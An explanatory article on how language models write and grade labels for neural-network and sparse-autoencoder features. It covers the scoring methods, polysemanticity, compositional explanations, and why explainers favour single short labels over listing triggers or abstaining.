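# Single-concept labels for neural features that respond to several concepts

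## How are neural features labelled, and how are the labels graded?

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe what the parts of a neural network respond to. One language model reads passages of text on which a chosen part of the network was active and writes a short description of what those passages have in common. A second model, or the same one again, then uses the description to predict where that part will be active in other passages, and the accuracy of those predictions gives the description's score. Researchers have labelled millions of network parts this way, far more than people could check by hand, so they rely mostly on the scores to separate good labels from bad. It has been clear from the start that many of these parts respond to several unrelated things, while the description is usually a single phrase.

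### Neurons, mixed concepts and sparse autoencoders

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, and each of its layers computes a new list from the previous one. A neuron is one position in such a list, and its activation is the number at that position for a given input. Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so each neuron has a separate activation at every token. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an easy case of a neuron whose activation is large at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere. When a researcher changes that activation by hand, the model's output shifts towards or away from blue things.

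Many neurons are harder to describe. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) discusses a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When the researchers computed images that increase the neuron's activation, they got the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They found no common shape behind these, such as a resemblance between headlights and eyes. A neuron is polysemantic if it has two or more unrelated triggers (kinds of input that activate it), and monosemantic if all its triggers belong to one concept. Polysemantic neurons also make a network's wiring hard to read because, as Olah and colleagues point out, a single connection between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible relations between concepts.

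Neurons in text models also mix concepts. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, cites 2020 work by Geva and colleagues in which the neurons of a small language model fired on an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns. This figure is only a rough guide to polysemanticity, because patterns that a person can tell apart may still be related concepts. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts share neurons and each one corresponds to a particular mixture of many neurons. Barez and colleagues treat superposition as a hypothesis, and note that polysemantic neurons can arise even in networks with enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

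Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo the mixing. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activations of one layer of a larger network. Its encoder turns the layer's activations, *h*, into a much longer list, *z*, and its decoder rebuilds *h* from *z*. In the standard version, training looks for the encoder and decoder that make this quantity as small as possible, on average, over a large body of text:

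‖*h* − decoder(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term is the error in the rebuilt copy. The second is the total size of the entries in *z*, which grows with every nonzero entry, so minimizing it pushes most entries to zero. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. Each entry of *z* may represent a single concept, since there is less reason for concepts to share an entry when tens of thousands are available and only a few dozen are in use at any token. But the formula measures only accuracy and sparsity, so it doesn't guarantee the hoped-for result of one concept per entry.

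A "feature" here means either a neuron's activation or one unit of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and it "activates" when its value is clearly above zero. An SAE for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, can have 131,000 features, all unlabelled. To label a feature, somebody has to look at the text on which it activates and work out what it stands for.

### From activations to a label

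People used to label neural features by hand. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 instead. They ran tens of thousands of short excerpts through an older model, GPT-2 XL, and showed GPT-4 the few that activated a given neuron most strongly, along with the activation at each token. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of the neuron. In a separate step, GPT-4 received only the explanation and some text and predicted the neuron's activations, and the explanation was scored by how well these predictions matched the actual activations. According to OpenAI's summary of the paper, the team did this for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Just over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI listed polysemantic neurons among the likely reasons, since it may be impossible to cover them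 in a short description. Even high-scoring explanations deserve some suspicion, because *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) found high error rates among the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident.

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues adapted the procedure to sparse autoencoders and released the code. The procedure has three steps.

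First, the researchers run 10 million tokens of general text through the network, in stretches of 256 tokens, and record every activation of every feature. Even with that much text, on average 30% of a layer's features in the 131,000-feature SAEs for Gemma 2 9B activated no more than 200 times, and half of those never activated.

A language model called the explainer then writes the label. The main experiments used Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta. For each feature, the explainer receives 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens between markers and their activation strengths listed underneath, and an instruction to keep the description short. How the researchers choose the passages affects how broad the label is. In one of the paper's examples, a feature activates in "will return to about its", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The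 explainer's label describes prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often indicating "a return, reversal, or shift in position, state, or context".

In the last step, a scorer, also a language model, gets the label and some further passages, but isn't told where the feature actually activates. For the "return" feature, the passages include "We needed to go back-to", a sentence beginning "The term 'regression' was", and a mention of a baritone singer. The scorer replies with a one or a zero for each passage. The program compares these replies with the recorded activations, and the label's score measures how well they agree.

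### Four ways to grade a label

That last example is a detection test, one of several kinds in use. The oldest kind is simulation, which comes from Bills and colleagues. The scorer predicts how strongly the feature activates at each token, and the score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted strengths *s* and the real ones *a*:

*r* = cov(*s*, *a*) / (σ<sub>s</sub> σ<sub>a</sub>)

Here cov is the covariance, which is positive when the predicted and real activations tend to rise together, and the σ's are their standard deviations. A value of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real activations, and 0 means they have no linear relation to them. Researchers usually test on a mixture of random passages and those with the highest activations.

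Paulo and colleagues argue for a simpler task. An SAE feature is zero on nearly all text, so most of what there is to predict is whether it activates at all. They therefore use the label to make yes-or-no predictions. In **detection**, the scorer reads whole passages and marks those on which the feature should activate, without having to find the token responsible. In **fuzzing**, each passage already has some tokens marked, and the scorer judges whether the marks are on the right tokens. An early version of the test from EleutherAI, the non-profit research group behind the code, put the wrong marks on random tokens within passages that do activate the feature, while the test described on Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* page puts them in passages that do not.

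The same page gives the formula for the score, which is the average of two rates:

score = ½ (TP/P + TN/N)

P is the number of examples on which the feature is active, and TP is the number of those that the scorer classifies correctly. N and TN are the same counts for examples on which the feature is inactive. The usual test has 100 examples of each kind, with the active ones spread evenly from the weakest activations to the strongest. A scorer that guesses gets about 0.5. In experiments by Paulo and colleagues, labels assigned to features at random had a median score of 0.51 on both detection and fuzzing. Real labels had medians of 0.74 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing, about halfway between guessing and a perfect score, so the typical label in a large collection is informative, but a scorer using it still makes many mistakes.

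**Embedding** scores use a small model instead of a chat model's judgement. The small model converts the label and each passage into vectors, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen activating passage lies closer to the label than a randomly chosen non-activating one, and chance is again 0.5.

The paper also introduces surprisal scoring, which measures how much a label helps a language model predict the words of a passage, and intervention scoring, in which researchers force a feature to activate and compare the label with the text the network then generates. Intervention scoring suits features that relate more to the network's next output than to the text it has just processed.

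These scores are not interchangeable. Across 800 labels, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 between simulation and fuzzing, but only 0.44 between simulation and detection and 0.28 between simulation and embedding. Two examples help explain the differences. A label describing web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. Fuzzing mostly required the scorer to tell marked links from marked non-links, while simulation required it to work out which pieces of an address activate the feature. Another label, about logical operators and conjunctions, scored 0.73 on simulation because the simulating model correctly picked out "plus" in a sentence about installation costs. Its embedding score was 0.43, slightly worse than chance, because that sentence does not resemble a description of conjunctions.

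The researchers also asked people to rate how well 81 labels fitted particular passages. Fuzzing scores correlated best with the human ratings (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60), detection (0.59) and embedding (0.32). They advise using more than one score where possible.

### Precision and recall

A label that predicts when a feature activates can be wrong in two ways, and each has a standard measure. Recall, or coverage, is the share of the feature's activations that the label accounts for. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the feature.

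EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Such features, which activate only when several conditions combine, are called compositional. Suppose a body of text contains 1,000 uses of "stop", of which 60 follow "don't" and 40 follow "won't", and the feature activates on only those 100. The label "the word 'stop'" then has perfect recall, because it covers all 100 activations, but a precision of only 10%. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" has perfect precision but a recall of 60%. Real networks contain such features. Bills and colleagues credit their co-author Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron in the original project and with first noticing that GPT-4's explanations were too broad.

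Detection and fuzzing measure recall directly, since TP/P is the recall on the test examples. They measure precision less reliably, because the result depends on which non-activating examples the scorer is given. If none of those examples contains the word "stop", the broad label loses no points for being too broad.

### What it costs, and what people use

Price is the main attraction. In the setup of Paulo and colleagues, writing labels for a million features costs about $200. Grading them costs more than writing them, and the amount depends heavily on the kind of score. These are the paper's estimates for 100,000 features, with 100 passages for each:

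| Score | Input tokens per feature | Cost with Llama 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 4,000 | about $50 (with a small embedding model) | – |
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Writing the labels for the same 100,000 features would cost $20, so adding even detection scoring raises the total cost about thirtyfold. The cheaper form of simulation also needs access to the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens it reads, which the providers of the leading closed models did not offer. Because of these prices, detection and fuzzing have replaced simulation in much of the work on SAEs.

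The code from that project, now a library called Delphi, remains in wide use. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, a report from a research programme's autumn 2025 cohort, Parkhamchuk and Payne call it the current standard for labelling SAE features. This is their judgement, not a count of users, but it is why they chose Delphi as their baseline.

Most people encounter these labels on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the features of open models. It began in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, using data and code from OpenAI. The site still offers the 2023 procedure of Bills and colleagues as *oai_token-act-pair*, with newer models replacing GPT-4. In June 2025 Neuronpedia added a more concise method, *np_max-act-logits*, to address problems with the existing one. It shows the explainer 24 tokens around each peak and the ten output tokens that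 the feature most promotes, and it produces labels as short as "Time words" or "adjust". By November 2026 Neuronpedia had 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million explanations from the community, according to its blog, *The Residual Stream*.

Newer techniques don't give each feature a fixed label. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from the AI company Anthropic that puts a model's activations into words directly. But Neuronpedia still shows features with short labels.

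A single-concept label can depend a good deal on which person or model wrote it. Neuronpedia displays two labels for one feature of GPT-2 Small. GPT-3.5 Turbo described the feature as "instances where something is being explained, described, or detailed", while GPT-4o mini, using the same method, described it as the phrase "lay out" and its variations. Labels are scored to show which is better, but the results are sometimes odd. Parkhamchuk and Payne report a feature for which Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. A human expert who had experimented with the same feature wrote a fuller label that also included "thus far" and "to date", and this label scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think that the human labels in their study were more accurate, and that the qualifications in those labels caused the scorer to make mistakes. If they are right, a label can score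 highly even if it leaves out part of what a feature responds to.

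## When does a feature stand for one concept?

A label is correct when it fits every input that activates the feature and no others, which gives it perfect precision and recall. One phrase is enough for a feature that activates on every mention of dogs and on nothing else. Other features need a label with an "or", an "and" or an exception, depending on how their triggers combine. A short label that leaves out an "or" is too narrow, while one that leaves out an "and" or an exception is too broad.

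### Or, and, except

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a mixed unit with rare triggers, a feature that activates on mentions of either Socrates or Los Angeles and is active on about one token in 10,000. A correct label has to name both triggers. If a quarter of the activations come from Socrates, the label "Socrates" has perfect precision but a recall of only 25%. A phrase broad enough for both, such as "famous names", has perfect recall but very low precision, because the feature is inactive on almost everything that fits the phrase. No short phrase does better, because anything the philosopher and the city have in common is also true of thousands of other names.

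EleutherAI's feature for "stop" after "don't" or "won't" has the form A AND B, where B is an OR of two words. A correct label states both the word and what comes before it. In general, leaving out one condition of an AND makes a label too broad, and leaving out one alternative of an OR makes it too narrow.

Some features have exceptions, in the form A AND NOT B. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) reports a neuron in an image network that responds to water and rivers unless they are blue. SAE features acquire exceptions through feature absorption, which Zhang and Wang describe as a general feature failing to activate on specific cases while other features take over its role. For example, a feature for dogs might stay at zero on poodles if another feature already covers them. The correct label would then be "dogs other than poodles". If poodles are rare, the label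 "dogs" is only slightly less precise, and a test could easily miss the error.

### Which list of concepts?

A feature that activates on dogs and cats looks like an OR of two concepts, but it may stand for only one if "pet" counts as a concept. Likewise, a feature that activates only on dogs can be seen as an OR of several concepts if each breed counts as one. A feature is therefore polysemantic only relative to a list of concepts. The granularity problem is that somebody has to choose how detailed that list is.

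Zhang and Wang therefore define "one concept per feature" only for a set of concepts fixed at a stated level of detail. Researchers can check directly whether features meet this definition in an artificial setting where they choose the concepts. Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a language model, so the evidence there depends on the level of detail chosen, the test passages, and the models that write and grade the labels. The size of the SAE also matters, because the same SAE can be too small for a detailed list of concepts and too large for a coarse one. If it has fewer features than the list has concepts, some features must cover several concepts or some concepts will have no feature. If it has more, some features will duplicate others or never activate.

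The number of concepts a feature responds to can depend on whether the list of concepts contains words or meanings. *MetaSAEs* (2026) reports an SAE feature that activates on both baked cookies and browser cookies, and another that activates on both a sudden flash and Adobe Flash. The cookie feature has one trigger on a list of words but two on a list of meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) counts by meanings and finds that 18–32% of the active features in each layer of GPT-2's SAEs did not separate different senses of the same word. An SAE with four times as many features gave nearly the same result. One feature activated about equally strongly for 232 ambiguous words, including "foot", "church" and "cell", so it has many triggers even on a list of words.

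There is a good case that polysemanticity is partly a matter of vocabulary. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified in different contexts, even if it has no natural human description. On this definition, a feature that responds to seemingly unrelated things could be responding to one concept for which people have no word. Mu and Andreas found a mild version of this. The best description their method could find for one neuron was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and in the pictures all three have vertical rails. The method could not produce the label "vertical rails" because the phrase wasn't on its list.

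Whether a feature stands for one concept matters to anyone who uses features to explain what a model did. A mixed feature's activation alone doesn't show which concept caused it. If a feature labelled "Socrates" also activates on a passage about traffic in Los Angeles, a reader who trusts the label will conclude that the passage has something to do with Greek philosophy. Mixing can also change what a network does, however people name the concepts. Mu and Andreas found a neuron that contributed to an image classifier's "clean room" answer and also responded to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the classifier's answer changed from "corridor" to "clean room". The same picture didn't cause this error in the other networks they tried, so the effect came from a mixture peculiar to this one. Barez and colleagues include such effects in their definition, calling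 a neuron polysemantic only if changing its activations affects behaviour associated with both concepts.

Testing can settle much of the disagreement about any particular feature. For example, checking whether a feature activates on hamsters can show whether "pets" or "dogs and cats" is the better label, whether or not "dogs and cats" counts as one concept. The choice between two labels is purely one of vocabulary only when both describe the same inputs. The Socrates and Los Angeles feature clearly mixes concepts on any reasonable list, because a concept that includes both also includes thousands of names that don't activate the feature. Many other cases are less clear, and any count of polysemantic features depends on how the researchers treat them.

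### An early attempt: neurons as formulas

Before language models wrote labels, researchers searched for the logical form of a neuron. Network Dissection labeled each neuron with the concept from a fixed list that best matched its activations. In 2020, Mu and Andreas extended the method to allow combinations of concepts using AND, OR and NOT.

Their main experiment used the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an image network trained to recognize scenes. The test pictures had pixel-by-pixel annotations from a list of 1,105 scenes, objects, parts and colours. For each neuron, Mu and Andreas marked the 0.5% of positions with the highest activations, and compared them with the positions at which a formula was true. Their score was the intersection over union:

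IoU = (positions where the neuron is active **and** the formula is true) / (positions where the neuron is active **or** the formula is true)

A perfect match gives 1, and either low precision or low recall pulls the score down.

There are far too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas used a beam search. The search first scored each concept on its own and kept the best ten. It then combined each of the ten with other concepts from the list, scored the new formulas, and again kept the best ten. It repeated this step until the formulas reached a maximum length.

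Longer formulas matched the neurons better. The mean IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts, and increasing the length further added little. Network Dissection had labelled one neuron "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula for the same neuron scored 0.17 and included baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts, but excluded football fields. Single labels also hid differences between neurons. Fifteen neurons shared the label "pool table", whereas 97% of the three-concept formulas were unique to one neuron.

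Mu and Andreas then examined 128 randomly chosen neurons by hand. They judged that 88 of them (69%) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while the other 40 (31%) responded to at least some unrelated things. The meaningful ones were of several kinds:

- 50 had formulas made of related words, such as words for towers or for bathrooms.
- 28 responded to a recognizable visual pattern although the words in the formula were unrelated, as with the vertical rails.
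- 10 were exceptions, such as water that isn't blue.

By this count, a long formula was usually not a sign of polysemanticity.

The method also described neurons in a language network, which read two sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The concepts were common words, parts of speech, and the amount of overlap between the sentences. Many neurons followed crude rules. One was active when the first sentence contained "man" and the second did not, and its activity pushed the network towards "contradiction". Neurons with higher IoU tended to be active when the image network was right (a correlation of 0.31), but in the language network they tended to be active when it was wrong (−0.60). This suggests that some neurons may be easy to describe because they use bad shortcuts.

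Even the best of these formulas left most of a neuron's behaviour unexplained. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) measured three-concept formulas on the same kind of network. On average, they covered 15% of a neuron's strong activations, and the neuron was strongly active on 18% of the area that fitted the formula. The paper also warns that lengthening a formula can raise the IoU artificially, so part of the improvement from 0.059 to 0.099 may not reflect a better description of the neurons.

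The 31% figure is also limited because it covers only the very highest activations. The 2023 paper divided each neuron's activations into five ranges and found a formula for each. It counted a neuron as polysemantic unless all five formulas were related, and by this stricter test about 85% of 128 neurons were polysemantic. One responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different strengths. These judgements are subjective, as the paper acknowledges, and the weak activations are hard to interpret. In the lowest range, 93% of the neurons had default formulas such as "black OR blue OR grey", which untrained networks also produce.

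The beam search also sometimes missed the best-scoring formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) introduced a search that always finds a best-scoring formula under the usual restrictions. When the annotated concepts overlapped, beam search returned a different formula from this search for 9% of neurons in one network, 23% in another and 39% in a third. Many of the better formulas used AND or AND NOT, although the improvement in score was small (from 0.073 to 0.077 on average in ResNet-18).

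In one of their examples, beam search described a neuron as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". No picture in the collection showed a ball pit in a dining room, so there was no evidence that the exception applied to ball pits. The formula "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit" applies the exception only to flowers, and it had exactly the same IoU. Two labels that differ only on inputs missing from the test will always get the same score.

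With language models, an explainer no longer needs a fixed list of labels and can write "vertical rails", but it still has to determine how the triggers combine.

### Why training leaves concepts mixed

SAEs were supposed to make this easier by giving each concept its own feature. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, explain why an SAE that does its job well may mix concepts anyway. They treat an SAE as a way of compressing activations. The rate, *R*, is the average number of active features per input, and the distortion, *D*, is the average squared error in the rebuilt activations. Ordinary training tries to keep both low. Mencattini and colleagues add a third quantity, the polysemanticity of the SAE's *m* features:

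*P* = (1/*m*) Σ<sub>i</sub> (1 − max<sub>ℓ</sub> cos²(*f*<sub>i</sub>, *v*<sub>ℓ</sub>))

Here *f*<sub>i</sub> is the direction of feature *i*, and *v*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the direction of concept ℓ. *P* is 0 when every feature points along a single concept and grows as the features become mixtures of concepts.

The best SAE can be worked out in a simplified model where every concept is either present or absent and all the concept directions are at right angles. An activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts present. A feature can add either one concept's direction or the sum of several to the SAE's reconstruction of the activation. The squared error is then the number of concepts that the reconstruction omits or wrongly includes.

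A small example shows what happens. Suppose that, in 100 tokens, concepts A and B occur together on 30, B occurs alone on 10, and C occurs alone on 20. The other 40 tokens contain none of the three. An SAE may have up to two features active at once. The totals for different sets of features are:

| Features | Concepts missed | Activations used |
|---|---|---|
| B; C | 30 | 60 |
| A; B | 20 | 70 |
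| "A and B together"; C | 10 | 50 |
| A; B; C | 0 | 90 |
| "A and B together"; "B without A"; C | 0 | 60 |

With room for only two features, the SAE with a merged feature makes fewer errors and uses fewer activations than either of the others. Replacing the B feature with the merged one recovers A on 30 tokens and loses B on 10. Mencattini and colleagues show that, in the three-concept case, this replacement reduces the error if and only if B occurs more often with A than without it.

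With a third feature, each concept can have its own, and the errors disappear. But the arrangement in the last row of the table is equally accurate with one-third fewer activations. Training rewards sparsity, so an SAE has a reason to mix concepts even when it has enough features to separate them. The resulting features are awkward to label because one fires only when certain concepts occur together, and another fires for a concept except in certain cases.

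Unmixed features cannot lower *R* + *D*. Mencattini and colleagues prove that, in the simplified model, this sum always equals the average number of concepts present if every feature stands for one concept. In the table, errors and activations add up to 90 in all three unmixed cases. Such an SAE can avoid an activation only by missing a concept, which adds an error. A merged feature covers two concepts with one activation, so it can bring the total below 90.

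Whether merging concepts is worthwhile depends on how often they occur together, which can be often even if they are uncorrelated. Two uncorrelated concepts that are each present on half of all tokens will occur together on a quarter of them, and that can be enough to make merging worthwhile. An earlier forum post, *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, gave a similar toy argument with two common concepts and a rare one, and the 2026 paper adds the exact conditions.

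The paper also proves, without the simplifications, that limiting *P* can never reduce the rate needed for a given accuracy, because a limit leaves fewer SAEs to choose from. The rate may stay the same, but in a simulation with 20 artificial concepts, forcing the features apart led to larger errors or more activations. In another simulation, an SAE with three features for four concepts started out almost unmixed, and its features became mixtures during training as the error fell.

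The theory's exact conditions may not hold in a language model, where concepts come in degrees, their directions overlap, and nobody can observe the full set. The theory explains why concepts that often occur together end up in one feature, but it doesn't explain a feature for both Socrates and Los Angeles, which hardly ever occur at the same token. A merged feature for A and B might also activate weakly when only A is present, because that activation still points partly in the direction of A plus B. Such a feature would look like an AND in its strongest examples and like an OR across its full range.

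Mencattini and colleagues conclude that reducing polysemanticity without losing accuracy or sparsity requires different training data. A different training objective can still reduce it if researchers accept some loss of accuracy or sparsity. *MetaSAEs* added a penalty intended to make features harder to break down into others, and the resulting SAE had separate features for the two kinds of cookie.

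## Why does the explainer give one label and rarely abstain?

An explainer that reads a mixed feature's examples usually writes one short label, rather than listing the triggers or abstaining by answering that it finds no single pattern. Often the examples don't include the second trigger. When they do, the explainer's instructions still favour a single phrase, and so does the training of some newer explainers.

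### What the examples leave out

An explainer can't name a trigger that it never sees. Suppose that 5% of a feature's activations come from a second trigger, and that the researchers pick examples at random from all the activations. The chance that *n* examples all miss the second trigger is 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 77% for five examples and 13% for forty. The same calculation for other shares gives:

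| Second trigger's share of activations | Missing from 5 examples | Missing from 40 examples | Appears at most once in 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 67% | 94% |
| 5% | 77% | 13% | 40% |
| 20% | 33% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The last column matters because an explainer can easily treat a single odd example as noise. Researchers need 59 random examples to have a 95% chance of including a trigger at least once if its share is 5%, and 299 if it is 1%.

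Many methods use the strongest activations instead of a random sample. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI showed GPT-4 only the top five of 60,000 excerpts for each neuron in GPT-2 XL. If a second trigger always activates the neuron more weakly than the main one, it will never appear in those five excerpts, however common it is. A trigger that causes only 5% of the activations can also fill all five places if those activations are the strongest, and the label will then describe only that 5%.

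The number was only five partly because the prompt listed every token with its activation, which took four times as many tokens as the text alone. The average prompt was 2,338 tokens long, and most of the models that Lee and colleagues used had context windows of only about 4,096 tokens. A simpler layout, with plain text followed by a list of the strongly activating tokens, took 959.

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found that the inputs that produce a neuron's lower activations are often very different from those that produce its highest. They also found that the highest activation range accounts for only a very small percentage of the neuron's causal effect.

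Sampling from the whole range of activations improves scores on average, but it can make a label worse. Paulo and colleagues give an example of each result. From the top examples of one feature, the explainer wrote a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. From random examples, it wrote a label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For another feature, the top examples led to a label about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89, while random examples led to a label about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54, barely better than guessing. The Buffy label also shows that an explainer can include both triggers in a label when it sees examples of both.

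### One neuron, several collections of text

The choice of text can also hide triggers. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, an older language model from Google, and looked at those that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer. In a collection of questions from the website Quora, these sentences were about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, they began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940. In novels, they described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who checked only one collection would have found a clear label for the neuron, but that label would have depended on which collection they checked.

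Neuron 221 was not unusual. For 25 randomly chosen neurons, two annotators read sets of ten top sentences and noted any pattern they found. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to each collection covering a narrow slice of the language and to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so the top sentences from any one collection tend to resemble each other. The annotators found patterns about as often (82%) for random directions in BERT's activations, which nobody would expect to stand for anything. A shared pattern among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron stands for that pattern.

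People also find patterns where there are none. Given sets of ten randomly drawn sentences, both annotators found a pattern in 14% of the sets, and only one did in another 38%.

The effect may be weaker for SAE features. Bolukbasi and colleagues used a single activation for each sentence, and any neuron or direction in BERT has some sentences at the top of its range. An SAE feature is usually zero, and its examples are at least cases where it was active. But the choice of text still matters. When Paulo and colleagues switched to text closer to the SAE's training data, the share of features with fewer than 200 activations fell from 30% to 15%. The median detection score hardly changed (0.74 and 0.76), but similar scores don't show that the two sets of labels agree. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets.

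### Instructions to the explainer

The explainer's instructions push it towards one phrase even when the examples show two triggers. *NeuronScope* (2026) criticizes earlier work for enforcing a single description, which it says leads to vague generalizations that miss specific activation patterns.

In Delphi, for example, Paulo and colleagues prompt the explainer for a short description of what the examples have in common, and add the rule "Do not make lists of possible interpretations." The rule may be meant to stop the explainer from hedging between guesses, but the correct label for a mixed feature is a kind of list. Another rule is "If the examples are uninformative, you don't need to mention them." A lone example of a rare trigger can look uninformative beside 39 examples of the main one. The last line of the answer must be an interpretation, and the prompt doesn't offer "no clear pattern"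 as an option.

Neuronpedia has been asking for ever shorter labels. In May 2025 it modified OpenAI's procedure to make labels more concise and to leave out padding such as "phrases related to", according to the page for its *np_token-act-pair-logits* method. Neuronpedia says another method, *np_max-act*, "forces concise explanations". Lin (2025) explains in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that people can read short labels faster, and that long ones take up scarce space in the site's graphs, which show many features at once.

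One of Lin's examples shows that a shorter label can lose information. The older method described a feature as a mix of locations, political words and code. With *np_max-act-logits*, the explainer labeled it "cities" because the output tokens the feature promotes were all cities. Lin considers this an improvement, and it is for a reader who wants to know how the feature affects the next word. But if the older description was right, the feature also activates on political words and code, and a reader who sees only "cities" can't know that.

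Some labels on Neuronpedia mistakenly include the explainer's reasoning, which shows what happens when the examples don't fit together. One appears on the page for Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general*. The feature's top tokens were "Lookout", "alan" (part of an Arabic greeting), "something", "locked", "time" and "DIAG". The explainer, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, wrote that the tokens were diverse. It then went back over its instructions, which called for 3–20 words, a single word, phrase or pattern, and no list of tokens. It tried several abstract formulas, including "Entity + Specification", and was starting again when the text broke off. Neuronpedia stored similar reasoning for a feature whose top tokens included "color", "money", "hiding" and "GPU", where the explainer wrote that it should return only a concise phrase.

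In a third case, a clear majority of the feature's top tokens were related. Six of the ten were forms of "menu", and the others included "ár" and "TAR". In the reasoning that Neuronpedia stored, the explainer described the list as "heavily dominated by variations of 'menu'". The label "menu" would suit most of the list but would give readers no sign of the other tokens.

The explainer never mentions in these accidents that it is allowed to answer that there is no pattern, though they are not a representative sample. Labels such as "common words or tokens", which Neuronpedia shows for one feature of Gemma 3 27B, may be the nearest substitute for that answer. A reader can't tell whether such a label describes a feature that really activates on common words or stands in for "I don't know".

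No published figure shows how often any of these explainers abstains, or how often it would if the prompt allowed it. Comparable figures exist for people, because annotators in the BERT study could answer "no pattern". Their results work out to "no pattern" in 67% of individual judgements on random sentences and 16% of those on neurons' top sentences. The annotators therefore abstained much more often when there was nothing to find, though they still made many mistakes.

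An explainer that abstained whenever its examples had no coherent pattern might abstain often. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) inspected 200 random features from an SAE for Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them (77.5%), the top examples had no coherent pattern. Neuronpedia's label was accurate for 23 of the other 45 and inaccurate for 22. These figures come from one layer of one model and depend on the researchers' own reading of the examples. Some of the 155 features may have a clear effect on the model's output even though the text that activates them looks random.

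### Leaving bad features to the score

Paulo and colleagues expect a feature with no simple description to receive a low-scoring label, which users can then filter out, so they don't rely on the explainer to abstain.

It makes sense to have the explainer give a label and then score it, rather than have the explainer abstain. A decision to abstain would be based only on the 40 examples the explainer was shown, while a score is based on new examples, including some on which the feature is inactive. Users can also set their own score thresholds, and a mediocre label may still be useful to some of them. The approach should work even for a feature with no pattern, because any label for it will fail on new examples.

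Filtering labels by detection score works much less well for a feature with one dominant trigger. Suppose that the main trigger accounts for 95% of the activations, that the label names only this trigger, and that the scorer makes no mistakes. The scorer will be right on 95% of the activating examples and all of the non-activating ones, so the detection score will be ½(0.95 + 1) = 0.975. If the second trigger accounts for a quarter of the activations, the score will still be 0.875. If the two triggers account for half each, it will be 0.75, which is about the median for real labels. A threshold strict enough to remove such a label would also remove about half of all labels.

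A low score is also hard to interpret, because it may reflect a poor label rather than a feature that is hard to describe. The food feature scored 0.54 with one label and 0.89 with another. The prompt's layout can also affect the score. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, Lee and colleagues raised the average simulation score from 0.17 to 0.21 by presenting the same kind of evidence more simply, but with GPT-4 there was no significant difference. Discarding features with low scores could also remove some that have a clear meaning, such as one Paulo and colleagues found that makes the model write words associated with reputation. No simple pattern describes the text that activates this feature, and its detection score was 0.6.

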